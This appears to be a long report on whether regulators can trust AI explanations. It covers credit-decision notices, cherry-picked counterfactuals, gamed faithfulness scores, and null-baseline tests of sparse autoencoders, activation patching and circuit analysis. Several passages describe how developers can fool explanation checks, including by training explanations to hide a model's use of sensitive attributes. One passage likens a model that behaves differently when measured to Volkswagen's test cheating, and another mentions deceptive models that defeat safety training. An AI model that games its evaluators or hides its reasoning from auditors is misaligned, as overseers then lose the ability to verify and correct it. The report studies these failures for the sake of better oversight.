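A regulator might respond by accepting an explanation only if several methods agree on it, but developers can target agreement too. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This could be useful if it leads to models that are easier to explain. But if a developer trained the model to make two methods agree, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

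### Why a lender can choose its explanation

Whether this freedom to choose is a problem depends on who is choosing. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer and the doctors who use it both want the most helpful explanation. A bank that refuses a loan would like an explanation that the applicant can't contest, whereas the applicant may want one that shows the decision was unfair.

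The bank has a lot of choice because a single decision can be explained in many ways. Every possible applicant can be plotted as a point on a map, with income increasing to the east and debt to the north. The model draws a border between the applicants it accepts and those it refuses, and a counterfactual explanation is a route from one refused applicant across that border. The route might go east (earn more), south (owe less) or diagonally (both). Even the shortest route depends on how much debt counts as equal to £1,000 of income, which the map doesn't specify.

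Real applications have many more than two inputs, so there are many more routes. Bordt and colleagues used a public dataset with 20 facts about each German loan applicant. With a common type of model, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for every applicant.

A lender can also influence the explanation through its choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction for the same patient differently depending on the model. For a typical German loan applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. Since both models may be about equally accurate, an examiner would find it hard to object to either.

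SHAP also lets the lender choose the reference group with which it compares each applicant. In a simple example with two groups of people, Bordt and colleagues compared one person first with their own group and then with everyone. The change moved almost all of the responsibility for the decision from one input to the other, even though the model and its decision stayed the same.

They also ran what amounts to a null baseline on breast cancer data. SHAP's explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from its explanations of the same classifier trained on random labels. SHAP may have described both classifiers accurately, but someone who saw only the explanations would have struggled to tell which classifier had learned anything about cancer.

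The lender can make any of these choices without lying or tampering with the model. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports that developers can also deliberately make post-hoc explanations hide a model's use of a sensitive attribute.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable wherever the two sides have opposing interests. They warn that explanation duties may give "a misleading appearance of compliance" if they become box-ticking. They expect that simple models people can read directly would be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this in an adversarial setting.

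They also argue that explanations are useless to an examiner who can run the model. To check whether an explanation is related to the model, the examiner must be able to submit cases and see the decisions. But with that access, the examiner could test the model directly, for example by comparing how it treats men and women with similar finances.

This is a strong argument about what regulators should do, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless to everyone. A rejected applicant can't run the lender's model, and a test for discrimination won't reveal that the lender has the wrong figure for the applicant's debts. Testing the model and explaining individual decisions serve different people, and a rule could reasonably require both.

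### Catching a cherry-picked explanation

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied whether an auditor could catch a lender choosing explanations to suit itself in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*. In their fictional example, Bob's model decides on loans using income, gender and years worked. It refuses Alice, who asks for an explanation under European data protection law. Bob tells her that the model would have accepted her if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, and when Alice reapplies two years later after a raise, she gets the loan. But the model would also have accepted her first application if she had been a man.

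Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes. By that standard he should have given Alice the explanation about gender, which involves one change instead of two. Hinns and colleagues therefore call an explanation cherry-picked if the provider's own ranking rule would have put a different one first.

But Bob could also look at the possible explanations before announcing his rule. In another example, there are five ways for a woman earning €25,000 in a temporary job to get a loan. Under the explanation with the fewest changes, she would get it if she earned €3,000 more and were a man. If Bob instead chooses the explanation with the smallest overall distance from her application, she would get it if she earned €1,000 more, had a permanent job and were a year older. The two distances are almost equal, at 1.044 and 1.025. Both rules are standard, so an auditor who saw only the second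 explanation would have no reason to suspect anything.

Hinns and colleagues tested detection on a public census dataset, using a popular tool that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. The provider avoided any explanation that changed a person's sex, marital status or family relationship. The auditor's ability to detect manipulation depended heavily on how much the provider disclosed.

With full access, the auditor has the model, the code, the ranking rule and the random seeds (the numbers that fix the tool's random choices), and can rerun everything. When the provider claimed to rank explanations by distance, the rerun showed that some of the reported explanations weren't the best available. When the provider claimed to prefer the fewest changes, many explanations tied, and the auditor found nothing wrong in the first 10 cases. In the first 100 cases, 8 explanations were worse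 than they should have been.

The paper calls detection "extremely limited in practice", which seems too pessimistic for an auditor with this much access. If 8% is a typical rate, a random sample of 10 cases would miss the cherry-picking about 43% of the time, but a sample of 50 would miss it less than 2% of the time. The harder problem is that even a perfect rerun can't show that the provider disclosed everything it tried. Bob could have tried many seeds or ranking rules and disclosed only the ones that gave him the explanations he wanted.

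An auditor with partial access might have the code but not the seeds. Such an auditor can't reproduce the explanations exactly and can only check whether they look worse than honest ones would. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, each with one run that avoided the sensitive features and one that could use any feature. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided them needed fewer changes on average, so its explanations looked better by the usual standard. The tool stops at the first explanation that works, and ruling out some features sometimes led it to a simpler one.

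Outsiders who have only the explanations, such as rejected applicants comparing their letters, have almost no chance of detecting cherry-picking. They may be able to detect it if the lender claims to use a simple type of model. Suppose a lender claims to use a basic linear model, but its letters show that a higher income helps women and hurts men. A basic linear model can't behave like that, so the lender must have left something out.

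An auditor who can run the model may not need to detect cherry-picking. In Alice's case, the auditor could change only the gender on her application and see whether the decision changed. Bordt and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. It doesn't depend on Bob's choice of explanation, but it would miss a model that used another input as a stand-in for gender.

Hinns and colleagues would rather limit the provider's choices in advance. They suggest that industries such as banking agree on methods, ranking rules and reporting standards, and that policy constrain the choice of seeds. This would make cherry-picking harder, but it could also lead to a standard toolkit that is hard to replace.

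### Better faithfulness scores

Researchers who find flaws in one faithfulness score may still think another could work. Hsia and colleagues point out that privacy researchers criticized several definitions of privacy before settling on a rigorous one. They also defend optimizing for a good benchmark. To lower the error rate on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, competing researchers had to make real advances in computer vision. A faithfulness score would be worth rewarding if developers could raise it only by producing more faithful explanations.

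*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes counting a faithfulness test as valid only if developers have trained the model on the kind of altered input the test uses. The model's reaction to missing words would then depend more on how it uses those words and less on how it handles strange text. This should help an honest developer get a more accurate score.

It would probably do less to stop a dishonest one, who could train the model to react to altered text in whatever way scores well. An earlier fix, a set of measures called EVAL-X, also failed, but for a different reason. It uses a separate evaluator model trained on text with random words missing. It is supposed to catch explanations that just encode the answer, such as highlighting a period for every positive review and a comma for every negative one.

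Hsia and colleagues passed the EVAL-X test by highlighting words that are more common in reviews with the predicted label. They chose these words using the model's answer but no information about how the model had reached it. From ten such words, the evaluator classified 83.7% of film reviews correctly, compared with 92.5% for the original model on the full text. The drop was too small to count as a sign of encoding. Training on partial text therefore addressed one weakness, but explanations unrelated to the model's reasoning could still pass.

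*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) tests the scores themselves. It edits language models to create pairs of explanations in which one is known to be more faithful, and counts how often a score ranks that one higher. A regulator could use this kind of test to reject scores that do little better than chance. But a score that ranks ordinary explanations well might still fail once developers optimize for it, so the test should also include explanations designed to score well.

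For images, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* describes a newer measure that correctly gives Fake-CAM a poor score, but warns that such measures still rely on altered images, which may look unlike anything in the model's training data. The newer measure fixes a known failure, but others may remain.

Older measures also remain in use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still lists comprehensiveness and sufficiency among the ways to measure faithfulness. It also lists a check of whether the inputs' shares add up to the total change in the model's output. SHAP's shares add up by design, so SHAP would pass even if its explanation were uninformative. A regulator who adopted this measure would favor SHAP without learning whether it was the best method for the job.

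Shanklin and colleagues doubt that any single score could work for every purpose. They rewrite eight existing measures in a common form and find that each tests a different claim about the model. A regulator therefore has to decide what readers should learn from the explanation before choosing a measure.

They apply this to a procedure that researchers at Wells Fargo, an American bank, proposed for choosing the reasons in adverse action notices. The procedure uses a version of SHAP and reports the inputs with the largest shares. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 points equally, so credit history and credit use get 2 each. A notice with room for two reasons would therefore mention missed payments and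 inquiries.

Yet fixing either input that the notice left out would remove all 4 points, more than fixing either input it mentioned. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it. The notice could accurately describe how SHAP divides responsibility among the inputs and still fail to help the applicant correct the most important error.

Ranking inputs by what happens when each is fixed alone would solve this case but cause trouble in others. If a model applies the same penalty for having one or both of two problems, someone with both gains nothing by fixing just one, so neither problem would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues therefore don't offer a replacement rule. They do think the purpose of a notice can settle some choices, such as comparing applicants with someone who only just qualified rather than someone with an excellent record.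 This would leave the lender less choice.

### Would regulated firms do the same?

Hsia and colleagues tried to game the scores, using public data and facing no penalty if anyone noticed. A firm that did the same would have to write software mainly to mislead a test, and an employee could report it or an examiner could find it in the code. Most firms would probably decide that a higher explanation score wasn't worth the risk.

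Some firms do take such risks, however. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) cites Volkswagen, which engineered cars to detect emissions tests and temporarily comply with the rules. This is very similar to a model that behaves differently when someone is measuring its explanations. The case shows that a large regulated company may cheat a test when enough money depends on it, though one carmaker is little evidence of how common such conduct would be among lenders or AI developers.

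Choosing a convenient explanation is much easier than tampering. It needs no secret software, every explanation the firm submits can be true, and the firm can defend its choice as professional judgment. The practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues already chose by intuition and habit when nothing was at stake. A regulated firm would have the same freedom and a stronger motive, so selective explanation is probably a more common risk than tampering.

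A lender chooses its explanation method once, and that choice affects every notice it sends. A lender that sends thousands of notices can't choose each explanation by hand, but it could filter out unwelcome ones automatically. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that banks could discard explanations that reveal the use of sensitive information, though this is not a report that any bank has done so.

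The experiments are most relevant to lending, because many of them used data similar to lenders' data and the same explanation methods. They are less informative about the largest language models, whose developers can offer other kinds of evidence, including findings about the model's internal computation. For lenders, the most useful missing evidence is a record of the explanations a firm generated but didn't submit. Comparing these with the explanations it submitted would show how selective the firm was.

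## Tests of whether mechanistic findings mean what they seem to mean

*Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops a mathematical theory for mechanistic interpretability, warns against "just-so" stories that have nothing to do with a model's internal workings. Mechanistic interpretability might still seem a safer basis for regulation than SHAP or LIME, because it deals with the network's own computation and so should leave a developer less room to choose a flattering explanation.

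But mechanistic methods produce scores too. Several research groups, none of them trying to get a model past a regulator, have found good scores where there was little or nothing to understand.

### How researchers score a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one point in a network as a sum of features. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, whose activity at each layer consists of 2,304 numbers. Their autoencoders had 73,728 features, with roughly 80 to 320 active at a time. In the standard version of the method, training minimizes

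(activity − reconstruction)² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most features to zero, in the hope that the few left over will match meaningful concepts, and λ sets how strongly it pushes.

Labeling 73,728 features by hand is impractical, so language models do it. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a language model read up to 15 passages that activated it strongly and wrote a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second model then read 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and used the description to guess which ones did. The feature's score is the share of correct guesses, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

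This score measures how well a description predicts when a feature is active. It doesn't measure whether the network learned the feature in training or uses it for anything. A feature that responds only to the word "papers" could score very well, even though it shows only that the word is there.

### Good scores on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of scoring against a null baseline. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained parameters with random numbers that had the same average and spread. They also tried randomizing everything except the vectors that represent individual words, and using the models as they were before training. They trained autoencoders on every version and scored 100 features from each.

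In many cases the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. A control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared scored close to chance, so the scoring could detect a complete lack of pattern. An ordinary random network receives the same numbers each time a word appears, which seems to be enough for an autoencoder to find features for particular words.

The descriptions can make such features sound much more meaningful than they are. In one fully random network, the passages that most strongly activated a feature all contained "Stark", as in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model described the feature as "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something", which could lead someone who read only the description to think the network had learned a concept of power.

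Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models, and the random networks did relatively badly when the models were small. They also found a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, while features in random networks still responded to only one or a few. They cite research on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Trained networks therefore do contain more for autoencoders to find, but a regulator who looked only at the average description score could miss it.

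### Autoencoders that are partly random

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made part of the autoencoder random instead. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction, meaning the pattern of activity it adds to the reconstruction. They tried fixing the encoder at random values, fixing the directions at random values, and letting the directions move only a limited distance from a random start. These are their main comparisons, where higher is better:

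| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the network's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Describing features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept, such as sentiment, from features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The editing test might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still naming French as the language people speak there. Its result is the most worrying in the table because the test intervenes on the model, and researchers usually trust interventions more than correlations.

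However, the table makes random autoencoders look better than they are. The close results for reconstruction and editing come from the version whose directions could move, as long as each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Each direction could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting one, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so these autoencoders could learn a lot. When the directions were fixed, reconstruction fell to 0.58 and editing to around 0.6. When the encoder was fixed, only about 30% of features had description scores above 0.7.

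The tests therefore detect some learning. But a regulator who set the pass mark for editing at 0.55 would approve an autoencoder whose directions were random, and nobody would know the mark was too low without the random versions for comparison.

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activity from 3,200 known features to count how many an autoencoder found. When some features appeared much more often than others, as happens in real networks, all four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity. Yet three of them found only 7–9% of the features, and the best found 43%. Almost all the features they found were common ones. An autoencoder could therefore get a good reconstruction score while missing a rare feature that a regulator may care most about, such as one that responds to requests for help with a weapon.

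### How activation patching credits a component

Activation patching gives each component of a network credit for a particular behavior. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, write the usual score as

credit = F(patched run) − F(unpatched run)

F measures how strongly the model favors a particular answer, which is Paris for the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum sentences. Researchers record F on the Colosseum sentence, first with the model's activity unchanged and then with one component's activity copied in from the Eiffel Tower sentence. The increase in F is that component's credit.

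After repeating this for every component, researchers keep the ones with the most credit as a candidate circuit, a part of the network that they think produces the behavior. Lan and colleagues add that researchers should check that each component is necessary by removing it and seeing whether the circuit reproduces the behavior less well.

The result can depend heavily on the choice of F. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, and the word's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. Suppose the model scores Rome 4, London 2 and Paris 0 for the Colosseum sentence, and ignore all other words. Patching component A raises Paris's score to 3, while patching component B lowers Rome's to 0.

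| | Score for Paris minus score for Rome | Probability of Paris |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | −4 | 1.6% |
| Component A patched | −1 | 24% |
| Component B patched | 0 | 11% |

B gets more credit than A if F is the difference in scores, but A gets more than twice as much credit as B if F is the probability of Paris. Both measures are reasonable, but B only makes Rome less likely and does not promote Paris.

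Lan and colleagues warn that this choice can change which components look important. A strange second sentence can also push the network into activity it never normally has, making components look more important than they are. Deleting words from film reviews causes a similar problem. A developer who wanted to leave an awkward component out of a report could try several measures and sentences until the component looked unimportant.

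### Many circuits for one behavior

Even if everyone agreed on the measure, several circuits might pass. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for the team to check a huge number of possible explanations. One network learned XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or checking separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

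Méloux and colleagues studied a network that computes XOR, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They found 85 circuits in it that reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations as a set of logic gates, all consistent with its activity, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

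The problem got worse as networks grew. The median network had 38 explanations of the first kind with two neurons per layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, which is encouraging because language models perform many tasks. But in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

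These totals overstate how many different explanations a developer could offer, since they count the same algorithm separately when it appears in different neurons. Méloux and colleagues also admit that their networks are very different from large language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should have to show why.

They also discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. An engineer may be happy with any explanation that predicts what the model will do and helps to control it. A regulator would find that standard harder to accept when the developer chooses which explanation to submit. A lender can pick a convenient counterfactual from many true ones, and an AI developer could likewise pick the most harmless-looking of several circuits that reproduce a behavior perfectly. Requiring the simplest circuit wouldn't solve this problem, because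 simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments.

### When the method solves the task itself

Another way to test an explanation is to treat it as an algorithm and check whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm predicts. Suppose researchers think that a network computes an intermediate fact before reaching an answer. They run the network on two inputs. They then take the activity that they think represents the fact in one run, copy it into the other, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. The share of correct predictions is called interchange intervention accuracy.

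A network may store a fact across many neurons. To locate it, researchers train an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges the network's activity so that the fact ends up in one place. They normally use linear maps, which amount to rotations or reflections. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when the map can be more complicated.

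They proved that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task can match any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as sentences can;
- every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart;
- every layer can still lead to any of the possible outputs;
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's steps;
- the network solves the task.

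Under these assumptions, a complicated enough map can use the information in a layer to produce whatever activity leads to the predicted answer. A perfect match is then no evidence of how the network normally works.

Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this is a practical problem too. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The proposed algorithm checks the order in which the names appear. They tested it on Pythia models with random parameters, which can't do the task. When the map was a small neural network, the algorithm still matched these models with 100% accuracy. With linear maps, the match followed the model's real ability much more closely, and came close to perfect only once the model was fully trained.

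The complicated map failed when the test sentences contained names it had not seen in training. Testing on new cases therefore seems a good way to catch the problem, but an auditor would have to choose them carefully, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names.

A regulator could require linear maps, which would remove most of the freedom in choosing a map. But there is growing evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, and a linear map could miss it. Sutter and colleagues offer no general solution and recommend deciding case by case. That is sensible advice for researchers but an awkward basis for a rule, because a developer could argue that its own case needs a more complicated map.

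### Two explanations of the same network

Peer review doesn't reliably catch these problems either. Two peer-reviewed studies examined how a simple network learned to combine permutations, or reorderings of a list. Given two reorderings of five items, the network had to work out the result of doing one after the other. Five items can be reordered in 120 ways, so there are 14,400 possible pairs.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the network represents reorderings as matrices, grids of numbers that can be multiplied to give the combined reordering. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup and argued instead that the network sorts reorderings into sets, such as all those that put a certain item in a certain position, and finds the answer by combining facts about which sets the answer belongs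 to. They supported this with causal experiments, but wrote that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult" to do this research and be confident in the conclusions.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then found structure that both studies had overlooked. The matrices in the first explanation also reorder a small set of learned vectors, which helps connect the two accounts. Lan and colleagues describe both earlier studies as partially correct.

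Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test, based on the idea that anyone who understands a network should be able to prove something about its performance without trying every input. Their program uses the explanation to build an idealized version of the network, then calculates how much higher that version scores the right answer than the runner-up. If the real network's outputs differ from the idealized ones by too little to close that gap, the real network must also give the right answer.

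With their explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying all the inputs, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. A false explanation can only weaken the program's guarantee, not make it untrue, which is a very attractive property for a regulatory test. But the method failed to give such a strong guarantee for more than half of these tiny networks, and it is unlikely to work on a frontier model soon.

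The third explanation came about 20 months after the first, even though the network had only one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand the task. A regulator who received only the first study would have had little reason to doubt it.

### Detecting a hazard without acting on it

A finding about a model's internal activity can be correct but give a misleading impression of the model's behavior. Basu and colleagues (2026) studied a medical AI model whose internal representations contained information about hazards. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the study found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting that information inside the model and what the model did in its output.

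Suppose a probe detects the hazard in 90 of 100 dangerous cases. With a gap of 53 points, the model's answers would deal with the hazard in only 37 of the 100. A developer could truthfully report that its model represents hazards with 90% sensitivity, and a regulator might reasonably conclude that patients are fairly safe, although their safety depends on the model's answers. A report that gives the probe's detection rate should therefore also give the rate at which the answers deal with the hazard, for the same cases.

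The gap also shows why probes can be useful. If a model contains information about a hazard but doesn't act on it, a hospital could use a probe as a separate alarm. The hospital would then need to test the alarm, including how often it gives false alarms. Training a model against an interpretability signal can degrade the signal, so a probe that worked well before such training may not afterward.

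### Which evidence holds up

These results are a strong argument against rewarding description scores or circuits that merely reproduce a behavior, but a much weaker one against mechanistic interpretability as a whole. Korznikov and colleagues say explicitly that they are criticizing how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not the method itself.

Mechanistic researchers can test their claims with causal interventions, which is an advantage over explanations that only look sensible. If a developer says that a component is responsible for a dangerous behavior, someone else can disable it and see whether the behavior stops. But the tests on random networks and partly random autoencoders show that an intervention can succeed for the wrong reason, so it needs a null baseline. Such baselines can take very little compute by an AI company's standards. Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder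 in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. Lan and colleagues, who want the field to develop common guidelines, include null baselines and causal tests among their examples of what auditors should look for.

Correct predictions about new behavior are better evidence still, because an explanation that only fits the original data will often fail on new cases. The overly flexible maps, for example, failed on unfamiliar names. Konrad and colleagues accept that researchers have found features and circuits that predict what models will do in ways that surface statistics can't. A developer would find it harder to fake such predictions if someone else chose the test cases after the developer had committed to an explanation.

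Mechanistic evidence would probably be a better regulatory target than SHAP or LIME if it came with these checks. It could easily be worse without them, because the developer has even more choices to make and far fewer outsiders have the skills to question those choices. Many of the checks also require access to the model's internal activity, whereas an examiner can test a lender's model just by submitting applications.

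In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a field whose scope and standards are still changing. They think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the crucial failures that other methods miss. The risks they list include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding and the diversion of resources from other safety work. But they also point out that ordinary safety training and adversarial testing are not robust against a deceptive model, which is the main reason to want evidence from inside the network.

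Konrad and colleagues argue that mechanistic evidence should inform decisions about deploying AI but not settle them. They would rely more on independent checks, monitoring after release, a right to appeal and the power to withdraw approval. This seems right for lending or medicine, where people can often find and correct mistakes. The approach is less reassuring for rare, hidden and catastrophic failures, since monitoring might detect them only after the damage was done. Mechanistic evidence would be most valuable for such failures, but regulators have the fewest past examples of them to test it against.

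## Credit decisions: the longest record of legally required explanations

Regulators have very few catastrophic AI failures to learn from, but American lenders have been explaining refusals to applicants for about fifty years. Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 in response to widespread lending discrimination, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now maintains and enforces.

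### What a lender has to tell a refused applicant

A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or explain how the applicant can ask for them. It has the same duty if it closes someone's account, worsens the terms or turns down a request for a higher credit limit.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) collects the purposes that Congress and the courts have given for this duty. Lenders who know they must explain their decisions should be less willing to discriminate. Applicants can learn how to improve their chances and can correct any wrong information the lender relied on.

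The lender must give its main reasons, and they must be specific. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or didn't score enough points. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official comments on Regulation B, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. A lender can't leave out a main factor because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against them, the notice must include it.

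But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant moved too recently. According to the comments, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The law is therefore strict about which factors a notice names but requires little else.

The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* includes a sample form with a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "Limited credit experience" and "Garnishment or attachment", plus a line for other reasons. A lender that uses the form properly has satisfied the law, which makes the form attractive. However, the appendix warns lenders not to tick whichever box comes closest. For example, a lender that counts only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

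### From the score to the printed reasons

Suppose a woman applies for a credit card, and the lender's scoring system gives her 135 points when she needs 200. To choose which reasons to give for refusing her, the lender can compare her points on each factor with an average. Under the official comments, this can be the average for all applicants or for those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

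| Factor | Her points | Average near the pass mark | Average for everyone | Shortfall, near the pass mark | Shortfall, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 45 | 65 | 15 | 35 |
| Share of card limits used | 20 | 45 | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 45 | 40 | 20 | 15 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 30 | 35 | 35 | 5 | 5 |
| Income | 30 | 32 | 40 | 2 | 10 |

If the lender prints two reasons, the first method lists her card use and the length of her credit history. The second lists her payment history and card use. Both methods are accepted, but the second ranks payment history as her biggest problem and the first ranks it third. If her file wrongly shows missed payments, only the second notice would prompt her to check. Printing four reasons would solve the problem here, because both notices would include payment history, but a model with hundreds of inputs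 has many more candidates for those four places.

A points system at least records how many points an applicant got for each factor. Many machine-learning models produce no such breakdown, so the lender first needs a tool such as SHAP to divide the prediction among the inputs. If the tool describes the model badly, every later step starts from a wrong list of contributions.

The lender then has to turn the inputs into written reasons. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) reports that lenders often automate this step but use their own judgment about which reason to give for which input. They can use the reasons on the sample form or similarly broad ones, which reduces legal uncertainty and reveals little about their models to competitors.

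In the example, the checklist has no box for the share of card limits used. The closest box is probably "Excessive obligations in relation to income". A lender that ticked it would break the rule, and the applicant might check her income when the problem was her card balances.

Some reasons don't come from the lender's model. If a lender automatically refuses anyone with a bankruptcy, it must disclose that. If it used a score from a credit bureau, another law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to list up to four key factors behind that score, or five if recent inquiries are among them. These factors don't count as the lender's own reasons, so one letter can contain two lists from two different models.

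### Testing whether the named inputs mattered

The study by Blattner and colleagues, a joint project of the nonprofit research group FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford, tested the step from the model's prediction to a list of inputs. The researchers trained several models on real credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. They then took 3,000 credit card applicants whom one model gave more than a 10% chance of default, and treated them as refused. Five companies that offer explanation tools named four inputs behind each refusal, and the researchers did the same with four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

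Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used two indirect tests. In the first, they looked for other applicants with very similar values on the four named inputs. If those inputs explain the refusal, the model should refuse these applicants too. In the second, they moved the four inputs in the applicant's favor where possible and measured how far the predicted risk fell. They ran both tests on randomly chosen inputs for comparison.

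| Test | SHAP, most harmful inputs | LIME | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex models: lookalikes approved (lower is better) | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Complex models: refusals reversed (higher is better) | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| Simple model: lookalikes approved | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Simple model: refusals reversed | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The SHAP tools in the table clearly identified inputs that affected the models' decisions. On complex models, LIME was hardly better than picking inputs at random, and changing the inputs it identified raised the predicted risk by about one percentage point on average. LIME did much better on the simple model, where changing the inputs it identified reversed more refusals than changing those identified by SHAP.

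A small choice about how to use SHAP also made a big difference. The four tools in the table picked the inputs that most raised the applicant's predicted risk. Two others ranked inputs by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, so they could list something that had helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. On complex models, about a fifth of the lookalikes for these two tools were approved. One of the two came from a company, so the mistake isn't limited to amateurs.

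The good tools mostly agreed, unlike many of the methods Krishna and colleagues compared. Much of the remaining disagreement on complex models disappeared when the researchers grouped related inputs. One tool might list mortgage payments 30 days late and another might list payments 60 days late, but both belong under mortgage delinquency. A broad reason can therefore be more reliable than a precise one, which complicates the case for making notices as specific as possible.

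Even accurate reasons may not help someone get a loan. With the best group of tools, changing all four inputs reversed only 13% of refusals by complex models. The researchers also asked companies to find changes that could get each applicant approved within a year. For complex models, the suggested changes often weren't enough unless they were numerous or impractically large. When a model has hundreds of inputs, each tends to matter only a little. Some of these applicants may have been far from approval anyway, and Blattner and colleagues don't see this as an argument against complex models.

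The study's tests can show that the inputs a tool picks do better than random or closely related ones, but not that they are the most important. The researchers also couldn't test the reasons an applicant would read, because the data provider required them to hide the descriptions of some inputs. They kept the companies' results anonymous, so a lender can't look up which product did badly.

Still, the results matter for regulation because Regulation B doesn't require a particular method. A lender could have bought one of the weaker tools in good faith and sent out notices that looked as convincing as other lenders'.

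### The Bureau's warnings and their withdrawal

The CFPB's view of these tools has changed with the administration. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) describes how the Bureau praised the "built-in flexibility" of Regulation B under the first Trump administration. The Bureau also protected one company from enforcement while the company experimented with new kinds of data.

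The Bureau became stricter under the Biden administration. In a 2022 circular, it told lenders that they can't use a model that is too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defense. It warned in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. The Bureau was directly demanding faithfulness, but it didn't specify how to test for it, so lenders could choose a test that their tools would pass.

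In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the Bureau told lenders that they can't rely on the reasons in the form's checklist when those reasons are inaccurate or too vague. For instance, if a model refuses someone credit because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" probably isn't specific enough. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" probably isn't either, and the lender would likely have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

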